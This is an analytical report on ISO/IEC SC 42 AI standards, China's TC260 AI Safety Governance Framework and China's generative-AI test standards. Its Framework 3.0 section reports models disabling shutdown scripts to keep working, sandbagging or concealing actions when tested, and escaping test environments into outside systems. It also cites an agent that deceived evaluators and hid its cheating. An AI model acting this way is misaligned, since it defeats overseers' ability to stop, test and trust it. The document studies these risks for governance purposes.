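A general text can also serve as the basis for a more detailed national one. In October 2025 China published GB/T 46347, a standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk. SESEC reports that the standard draws on ISO/IEC 23894 to describe the risk management process, and adds its own risk levels and a quantitative method for assigning them. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves each country to make the most consequential decisions, such as where one risk level ends and the next begins.

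Rivalry between countries may not fully explain how they vote, because delegations include company experts. China had 106 experts registered with SC 42 by July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), but a national delegation may speak partly for multinationals that also have staff in other delegations. These companies may want a common text because they sell in many markets, and they may also want one that is cheap to comply with. Their influence is another possible explanation for weak standards, which makes rivalry a less likely cause.

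The best argument for a modest text is that rivals might use it. China has adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and AI management systems as national standards, and the US company Anthropic also uses the management standard. A strict document that China or the United States rejected would not have achieved even this shared use. How much adoption improves safety depends on whether the standard makes companies do anything they weren't already doing, which can't be determined from adoption figures alone. A shared text did not satisfy the EU, which decided to write its own standards for the AI Act.

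An international standard may do little to bind even the country that leads its development. Chinese experts lead ISO/IEC TS 25568, which gives guidance on addressing the risks of generative AI. At a December 2025 meeting that SESEC observed, Alibaba Cloud experts who were contributing to the international text proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They planned to borrow the international framework but rewrite so much of the technical content that the result would not count as an adoption, even a modified one. The reason an Alibaba expert gave was that the international specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China.

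Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard urgently, even before the ISO/IEC version, partly to gain a first-mover advantage in shaping the safe development of China's generative AI industry. This is better evidence of acceleration than anything in the history of TS 8200, because the participants gave a competitive reason for haste. But the advantage they described concerned the domestic industry, so competition between companies could explain the urgency as well as competition with Washington. The plan also risks fragmentation, because a foreign developer that followed the international guidance would recognise the structure of the Chinese standard but might still have to meet different technical requirements.

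## What international standards say about frontier and catastrophic risk

Rivals can weaken a safety requirement only if someone has proposed it. According to ISO's catalogue, SC 42 had published 43 documents by mid-2026 and had 49 more in development. None of the titles mentions frontier AI, catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. They cover subjects such as data quality, healthcare and "AI-enhanced nudging". A few projects, such as those on red teaming and incident reports, come closer to frontier safety.

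### The main standards

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, choose controls and audit itself. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation may leave one out if it justifies doing so. The organisation also decides which activities the management system covers, how much risk is acceptable and how to test its products.

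ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. According to an outline of the European edition, an organisation defines its risk criteria, identifies and evaluates risks, decides how to treat them, then monitors and records the results (ISO/IEC, 2024). Any organisation can customise the guidance to its context (ISO/IEC, 2023).

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. Advai (2025), a company that tests AI systems, describes it as a way to find out what harm a system might cause to individuals and society. That description is broad enough to include a pandemic started with a model's help, but the organisation doing the assessment decides which harms to study.

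The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2 applies general software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to select the tests (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 3, still a draft in mid-2026, covers verification and validation through mathematical proof methods, simulation and evaluation. Part 7, also in development, will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Its scope includes choosing objectives, planning attacks and reporting findings. Part 8 will set requirements for assessing the quality of text generators, "which encompasses safety". The scopes don't name any dangerous capability that testers must look for, or any result that should stop a release.

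TS 25568, the Chinese-led guidance on generative AI, will cover sources of risk, the people exposed to them and possible treatments. A document on the Bureau of Indian Standards' website, which appears to be the original proposal, gives leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement and prompt-based attacks as examples.

### Coverage of six frontier-safety practices

In the table below, "covered" would mean that a document tells developers to carry out the practice. "Touched on" means that a document allows for the practice or deals with part of it, but lets the organisation decide the rest. The marks are based mainly on the documents' scopes and outlines.

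| Practice | 42001, 23894, 42005 and 42119 | Basis for the mark | Other SC 42 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Touched on | 42119-2 uses risks to "identify suitable test practices"; the draft 42119-7 covers red teaming | TS 25568 (draft) covers risk analysis for generative AI |
| Capability thresholds that trigger action | Touched on | 23894 has a step for "defining scope, context and risk criteria" | None |
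| Protection of model weights | Absent | No scope mentions weights | None; another subcommittee, SC 27, handles information security |
| Loss-of-control safeguards | Absent | No scope mentions losing control of a system | Touched on in TS 8200 (controllability) and the draft 42105 (human oversight) |
| Outside evaluation | Touched on | Outside auditors can certify a management system under 42001 | 42006 sets requirements for those auditors |
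| Incident reporting | Touched on | Control A.8.4 in 42001 concerns telling users about incidents | The draft 25870 lists the data that a report should contain |

None of the six practices is fully covered. The gap on model weights exists partly because general information-security standards apply to any valuable file, and other committees are writing AI security standards. On loss of control, TS 8200 covers handovers between a system and its controller, which is a different problem from a model that evades correction.

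*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares ISO's risk standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the ISO standards, risk criteria are the terms an organisation uses to judge how serious a risk is. The companies' frameworks turn those criteria into capability thresholds, which are specific levels of capability at which a model must have specified safeguards. A company following ISO/IEC 23894 could decide to accept only a "low" risk of severe harm without saying which test result would count as more than low.

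Ziosi and colleagues found that the company frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The ISO standards are better at requiring that kind of reasoning, and they put more emphasis on whether the whole risk management system works. But they rarely include third-party testing, and neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor the general risk standard ISO 31000 explicitly addresses incident reporting.

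SC 42 has begun to fill the reporting gap with ISO/IEC 25870. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements in five categories, the largest of which covers the incident and the harm involved. The draft counts near misses as incidents. It doesn't cover when an organisation should report, who should do it or who should receive the report, so a company could complete the form without sending it to anyone. The target publication date is October 2027.

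### A certificate without a catastrophic-risk test

Suppose a company sells a very capable general-purpose model as an office assistant and wants a 42001 certificate. It adopts an AI policy, puts an executive in charge and lists the risks: the assistant might leak customer data, give wrong answers or treat job applicants unfairly. The company rates these risks against its own criteria, assesses the effects on users and chooses controls. It tests the model for accuracy and leaks, and keeps records. An outside auditor checks the records, finds that the company followed its process and recommends certification.

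Nobody has tested whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a power grid. According to Software Secured's *AI Security and Pentesting Requirements*, ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a penetration test (a simulated attack) by name, though auditors expect technical evidence that safeguards work. The audited company has that evidence for privacy and accuracy, but it has no safeguard against weapons misuse for the auditor to check.

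A well-informed auditor might ask why weapons aren't on the company's risk list, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to consider effects on society. The company could reply that it thinks the risk is remote for an office product. The auditor could challenge that judgement but would have no list of catastrophic capabilities to enforce.

Even the risks on the list may get little testing. Parsons writes in *AI Penetration Testing* that most organisations are good at policies and risk registers, but few check whether their AI controls work. His employer, the certification company LRQA, sells such checks, so it has an interest in reporting that few organisations do them. Anthropic, which tests its models for some dangerous capabilities, also uses 42001. A buyer therefore can't tell from the certificate alone whether a developer has tested for dangerous capabilities.

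### Explanations for the gaps

Slow procedure accounts for part of the problem. SC 42 approved the 42001 project in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) and published the standard in December 2023. The risk guidance, 23894, came out in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT (Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* gives both publication dates), so its drafters had almost no time to react to the new systems.

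Newer work has also taken a long time. In November 2022, SC 42 registered the project that became Part 3 of the testing series. The draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and a second version followed in February 2026. *Opening Plenary Report* (Filip, 2024) lists two other projects, including the one on nudging, that moved from 18-month and 24-month schedules to 36 months.

The slow standards process explains why documents come out late, but not why SC 42 had no frontier-risk project in its catalogue. SC 42 can open a project with a 12-week vote, and by mid-2026 more than three years had passed since ChatGPT's release.

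Immature measurement better explains the missing thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models have become harder to test reliably before release, because they more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and quotes the view of Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret. A model that fails a biology test probably can't help someone build a biological weapon, but one that passes may not be much help either.

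A committee would be unwise to set a pass mark for dangerous-capability tests while the science is immature, but it could still write a test procedure and leave the pass mark open, much as the red-teaming project does for tests in general. Standards for protecting model weights and reporting incidents don't depend on measuring dangerous capabilities, so the immature science doesn't justify the gaps in those areas.

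Frontier developers' preference for their own frameworks helps explain the rest. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A company can revise its own framework without waiting for 49 countries, and it keeps discretion over how much to disclose. SC 42, by contrast, depends on others to propose projects. The OECD and the engineering consortium MLCommons are among the organisations with formal liaison status there, but no AI safety institute has that status, and neither does the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry-funded non-profit (ISO). Experts from the institutes and the Forum could still join through a national delegation.

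*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) suggests that experts from competing powers often agree about which safety practices are needed. If rivalry were the main influence on the safety content of standards, they should disagree. The report was written for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, and had contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Britain's standards body. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and ensuring that humans can take over or shut a system down. It also calls for better incident reporting. These recommendations don't represent any government's position, so national delegations could still vote differently.

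The history of ISO/IEC 25870 is also evidence against rivalry as the cause. The standard began as a framework of 29 criteria from the OECD, to which China does not belong. The OECD asked SC 42, which includes China, to turn the framework into an international standard, and the committee agreed. China's membership did not prevent work on one of the six practices once the OECD asked for it.

The best explanation is therefore that the people who know most about frontier models have proposed little and, in the case of thresholds, that measurement methods are immature. There is no evidence that standards were diluted, because no stronger frontier text is known to have reached SC 42 and been cut. Rivalry may discourage proposals indirectly, since American developers may not want to discuss weapons-related tests with Chinese engineers. But the American developers could propose rules on incident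 reporting without revealing such tests, and they have mostly left that to others too.

### Proposals and their results

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the strengths of company frameworks and ISO standards. A future frontier standard would require developers to justify their thresholds and link them to the likelihood and severity of harm. It would specify when to bring in outside experts and require protected channels for reporting incidents. Developers would also decide in advance how they could respond to a bad result, such as by strengthening safeguards, halting development or not releasing the model.

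Other proposals concern who should write the text. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that government safety institutes are well placed to help because they combine technical expertise with a public mandate. The paper compares three groups of countries that could develop standards with the institutes' help:

| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
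|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the EU, Britain and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42's wide membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Fort presents the groups as complementary. The Seoul signatories could write a text quickly and submit it to SC 42 later, while the institutes would advise their national standards bodies in SC 42. The plan's weakness is that it gives the most contentious subject, safety thresholds, to a group without China, and Fort acknowledges that China might reject the result as illegitimate. Interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) is also an odd choice for SC 42, because the paper itself reports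 that NIST thinks the subject needs more basic research before standardisation.

The institutes have so far done little of this through SC 42. In October 2026, Britain's institute promised to work with companies on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", without seeking to impose requirements (AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Singapore has gone further through the formal standards process. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), it proposed Part 8 of the testing series, which SC 42 considered at its April 2026 plenary with American and Chinese experts present.

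Roberts and Ziosi's idea of leaving detailed tests to quicker partners has made some progress. MLCommons develops risk benchmarks that feed into standards work, and its volunteers can contribute without going through ISO's procedures. But lighter document types haven't reliably saved time. All four of these parts of the testing series are technical specifications, and Part 3 has still been much delayed.

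NIST's Zero Drafts project writes preliminary texts for standards bodies to develop, to save time at the start of the process. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) supported the project's planned standard on testing and evaluation.

American companies and officials also made broader proposals in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for complementary national and international frontier standards, common measurements and shared protocols for incident reporting, with the United States in the lead. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China. In October the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier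 Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. Neither document is an ISO or IEC standard.

The most direct attempt to write a formal frontier standard comes from INCITS, an ANSI-accredited US standards developer. It has started work on a framework for the "unique risks" of frontier AI, including biological and advanced cyber threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts to join in June. The Frontier Model Forum's director endorsed the project, which suggests that frontier developers are willing to work on a formal standard, at least in the US. INCITS also prepares American positions for SC 42, so the United States could propose the finished framework there. China and the other members would then have to take a position on a specific text on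 frontier risk.

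## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

In China, TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. The framework lists the risks of AI, pairs them with technical countermeasures and advises developers, companies and users on what to do about them. The first version covered some of the same dangers as the frontier risk framework that the American committee INCITS began in 2026.

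### Authors and legal force

TC260 writes the Framework with other organisations. The Cyberspace Administration of China guides the project, and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, brought the drafters together for version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba, Huawei, research laboratories, universities and influential state-linked technical institutes in that version's acknowledgements. The announcement of version 3.0 on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre as drafting bodies. It also mentions companies and research institutes without naming them.

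The Framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. A company that ignores it breaks no law but may have more trouble satisfying its regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that this suits the internet regulator, which has not rushed to write new binding laws since its generative AI rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

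The Framework matters most for the standards that follow it. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by autumn 2025 some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio network's website, 央广网, Tang Ning of an alliance of cybersecurity companies suggested that the alliance's members could also write group standards that might later become industry or national ones.

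Version 1.0 of the Framework covered weapons and loss of control, but China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms and left out frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

### How the structure changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as made-up facts in a model's output or the theft of its parameters. Application risks come from its use, such as the use of a cloned voice to get past an identity check. In Version 2.0, TC260 added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects on society and the environment, including job losses and energy use.

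Version 2.0 also introduced a five-level scale for the seriousness of risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where and how widely people use the system, and on how intelligent it is. A model that drafts emails for one office would therefore rank lower than the same model helping to run a national power grid. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level" and note that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt it. Two regulators could therefore give similar systems different grades.

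TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and the three grading factors. The main structural change is in the application risks, which now begin with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), then robots and other "embodied" AI, and then AI-driven cyberattacks.

| | 1.0 (9 September 2024) | 2.0 (15 September 2025) | 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
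| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with agents first among application risks |
| Grading | Only the idea of grading AI systems | Five levels, three factors | The same three factors |
| Advice arranged by | Type of developer, provider or user | Stage in the system's life | Stage in the system's life |
| Open-weight models | Flaws inherited from reused models | Flaws that spread, and criminal misuse | Removable safeguards, and copies that nobody can update |
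| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | A principle, with emergency stops | Also a flaw in current models, with reported examples |

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that version 3.0's approach to testing combines a company's own assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. An official from the regulator's technical centre said in the 央广网 report that China still urgently needed routine professional tests of models' safety guardrails and tests for poisoned training data.

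### Weapons, open-weight models and loss of control in 1.0 and 2.0

Much of the Framework's frontier-risk content dates from version 1.0, published in 2024. In that version, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data and to trace how customers use their systems. It also described AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself and attempt "to seize control from humans", but it presented this as a future problem and listed it last under ethical risks, after AI's effects on employment and education.

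Version 2.0 explained the weapons risk more fully. Sheehan and Singer regard it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training. TC260 was also concerned that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Like 1.0, version 2.0 proposed filtering the training data as one countermeasure, but that wouldn't stop a model from finding the same material in an outside library.

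The same was true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese developers had released many of them, generally with government support, and Sheehan and Singer describe 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. A flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Version 2.0 recommended only that the assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened".

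Version 2.0 was more specific about loss of control. It called for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a new appendix said that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported that version 2.0 also introduced a principle on preventing runaway AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary cited by Sheehan and Singer that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

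### What is new in 3.0

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Chinese experts had raised this concern at least a year earlier. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 of losing control of AI through recursive self-improvement.

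The statement of principles in version 3.0 still makes innovation the first priority, and TC260 did not propose a slower pace in response. The statement also calls for active study of "consensus guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. The passage commits China only to studying such guidelines and doesn't specify what they would contain.

An earlier expert report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the internet regulator, gives some idea of what they could include. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* lists the report's proposals, including joint limits on AI use in weapons-related fields, shared early-warning tools, and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments or model releases. There is no direct evidence that TC260 had the expert report in mind.

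The fifth principle in 3.0, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", dates from 2.0, but its text in 3.0 begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Another principle in 3.0 is to take timely action against risks to human survival and development. The corresponding passage in 1.0 covered only national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals.

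A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" gives these general concerns concrete examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down. They changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better assessment.
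- Some exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make safety limits fail and let models evade human intervention. It also questions whether safety tests remain valid. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes the same measurement problem.

The third example closely resembles an incident from July 2026. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电 on a United Nations scientific briefing, describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise, broke into another company's systems, deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating. TC260 names no company in the box, but if it meant this incident, it took only about two months to include it.

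The box is in the part of version 3.0 on model flaws, alongside made-up answers and prompt attacks. Version 3.0 therefore treats loss of control partly as an engineering fault that testers can look for today, though it still lists it among the derivative risks as well. Version 1.0 presented it only as a distant ethical question.

Agents receive the most new space. The annex "Agentic AI risk management framework" takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for the annex on grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI. The main text describes four kinds of agent risk:

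1. An agent has more permissions than it needs, or an attacker steals its credentials.
2. It misunderstands the user's intention, or somebody hijacks its goal.
3. It relies on a tool that an attacker has tampered with.
4. Its memory keeps false or sensitive information.

These are mostly everyday security problems. TC260 had studied them earlier in 2026 in a 90-page report that identified 11 threats and recommended limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets those recommendations as showing some concern about loss of human control, although TC260's report focused on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use.

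Version 3.0 also covers agents that start cyberattacks without being told to. An agent with a legitimate task might decide that breaking into a system is the quickest way to finish it. TC260 says this could cause large cyber incidents without warning.

Version 3.0 is also more specific about open-weight models. Users can remove or weaken these models' safeguards, and developers can't patch every copy. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which reproduces a state television interview, 3.0 prohibits certain ways of downloading and using such models, though the Framework has no legal force of its own. TC260 criticises closed models too, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. This criticism is technically correct, and it applies mainly to American companies because the best Chinese models are open-weight.

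### Where rivalry enters the text

The clearest sign of rivalry in the Framework is its treatment of export controls as a safety risk. In version 3.0, TC260 writes that "individual countries" use technological monopolies, export controls and other unilateral measures to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain, creating a risk of losing access to chips, software, tools and services. The text names no country, but the United States is the obvious target. Version 1.0 had a similar passage without the word "services".

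TC260 places supply cut-offs beside defects in chips and backdoors in software. A cut-off fits more easily under *anquan*, which also covers security, than under "AI safety" in its usual English sense, because the AI system itself harms nobody. A hospital that suddenly loses updates for its diagnostic system does have a reliability problem. But the words "maliciously" and "unilateral" assign political blame, and American delegates would be unlikely to accept them in an ISO/IEC text.

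China accepts export controls in principle. In version 1.0, TC260 told Chinese companies to follow export control requirements when providing models and algorithms abroad. By October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was analysing new Chinese controls on AI exports.

The other trace is in the international institutions the framework names. Version 1.0 supported "open platforms" for international cooperation without naming one. Version 2.0 referred to the United Nations, the G20, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the BRICS group of emerging economies. The cooperation principle in version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative and open platform, and calls for countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards.

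China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping backed it later that year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found few details about how it would work. Geopolitechs expected it to represent China and its allies internationally, including at the UN, while the Cyberspace Administration kept to its own rules at home. Geopolitechs also expected the organisation to displace the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

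The new organisation could divide international AI standards into competing sets if it published its own safety standards and members adopted them instead of ISO/IEC texts. Its mention in version 3.0 is an early sign of that ambition but has not created any requirement that conflicts with ISO/IEC standards. The organisation could also give developing countries that have little influence in SC 42 a way to take part in standards work.

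The rest of the Framework gives little support to the idea that rivalry weakens or divides safety texts. Its frontier-risk content grew in each version, although adding risks to a voluntary document is easy. Western researchers also study the dangers in the box on autonomous behaviour. TC260 attributes the yearly updates, which could look like acceleration, to new technology and new risks. The rapid improvement of agents explains the timing and content of 3.0 at least as well as competition with Washington does.

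### Sincere concern or a bid for leadership

Sheehan and Singer judge the Framework's motive by asking who it is for. If it is mainly for foreigners, it is best read as diplomacy, but if it addresses Chinese ministries, developers and standards writers, it is more likely to reflect what officials think and plan to do. They conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and China took a different AI initiative to the UN the following week. Version 1.0 had also led to domestic standards.

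Other Chinese institutions are addressing the same risks, which supports the view that the framework's concern about them is sincere. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Building tests takes more effort than adding a paragraph to a framework and is harder to explain as a message to foreign diplomats.

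Good evidence also supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and has supplied official English translations of all three versions. SESEC considered version 1.0 well suited to international adoption, and an expert interviewed by China Daily said that version 2.0 offered a "China solution" to global AI governance. Schaefer (2026), who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, includes the rules of global AI governance among the prizes in a decade-long AI race.

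The release date of version 3.0 is weak evidence for this reading, because TC260 released all three versions in Cybersecurity Week, which is enough to explain the timing. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi met President Trump in Washington. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) recounts that on the day of the release, China's foreign ministry rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over an essay that called AI development a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Lim thinks Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards, which is compatible with real concern about the risks.

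Some American analysts doubt the concern because of China's behaviour in negotiations. An expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said Beijing had used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information, and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations saw little willingness in China to make and keep strong international commitments. These are reasons to doubt a future treaty, but they are weaker evidence about TC260, because the foreign ministry, which sent the diplomats, doesn't write the Framework.

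*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) makes a more persuasive sceptical argument. Lee accepts that officials worry about AI but thinks their most immediate concern is the Communist Party's control over information, data and social order. Her main evidence is an essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in the same month as version 3.0. It lists six categories of risk, starting with political security, which includes fake videos of leaders that could cause unrest. Lee also argues that Chinese developers fear punishment for politically sensitive output more than any future capability threshold. She works for an American think tank focused on strategic competition, but Sheehan and Singer similarly find that content control has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules.

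Lee's argument is about the order of priorities, and it is consistent with a smaller group of officials and scientists taking frontier risks seriously. That group hasn't persuaded everyone in the system. Concordia AI's 24th newsletter also covers a state think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the government hadn't yet decided what to think about it.

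The evidence fits a mixture of motives. The technical detail on agents and deceptive models would be odd if the aim were only prestige. The passages on export controls and the World AI Cooperation Organization are hard to explain without rivalry, but they are short, and a company could follow nearly all of the Framework's technical advice without taking a side on either issue.

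## China's testable AI safety standards

TC260's Framework is advisory, but companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have to assess their services when they register them. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003, set the first detailed tests. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654, turned most of those tests into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

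### The tests for generative AI

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. The developer writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
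| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Its staff draw 1,000 questions at random from the bank and read the answers. If 930 answers contain none of the 31 risks, the chatbot scores 93%, above the pass mark of 90%. The company then uses automatic tools, such as keyword filters, to check answers to at least 1,000 questions, with the same pass mark.

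The chatbot is also tested on whether it refuses the right questions and answers the rest. The company writes 500 questions the chatbot should refuse and 500 it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. It then tests the chatbot on at least 300 from each set. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse (285 out of 300) and no more than 5% of those it should answer (15 out of 300). A developer therefore can't pass by blocking every question that touches on politics.

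The pass marks are averages, so a chatbot can do very badly on one risk and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A chatbot that gave bad answers to those 25 and no others would score 97.5%. It would probably pass the refusal test too, because that test's bank of 500 needs only 20 questions on terrorism. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and a chatbot can miss 15 questions and still pass.

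GB/T 45654 sets separate checks for training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the developer samples it and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. The developer samples the data again after collection and filters all of it before training. For the final assessment, staff read at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Automatic tools check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. These checks apply separately to text, images, audio and video.

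GB/T 45654 is voluntary, but registration gives it force. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment, and SESEC describes TC260-003 as the yardstick for that assessment. Under TC260-003, a company could do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and had to submit the report with its registration. If the company did its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report. GB/T 45654 also supports registration, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. China Briefing (2026) reports that more than 700 models had been registered by the end of 2025, and that outside help with one registration costs 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000).

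### Political content and catastrophic harm

At least three of the 31 risks, accounting for at least 150 questions, are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national interest or image, and encouraging separatism. Others in the same group, such as "false and harmful information", can be political too. Danger to someone's physical or mental health is a single risk with a minimum of 20 questions. Terrorism and violence have 50 each, but the listed risk is promoting them, not giving practical help with an attack.

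GB/T 45654 doesn't require any test questions about biological weapons, large cyberattacks or an AI system that copies itself. A developer could include a question about nerve gas in the category for danger to health, but doesn't have to. The 90% pass mark may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be far too low for these questions, because a model that gave useful weapons advice one time in ten would be dangerous.

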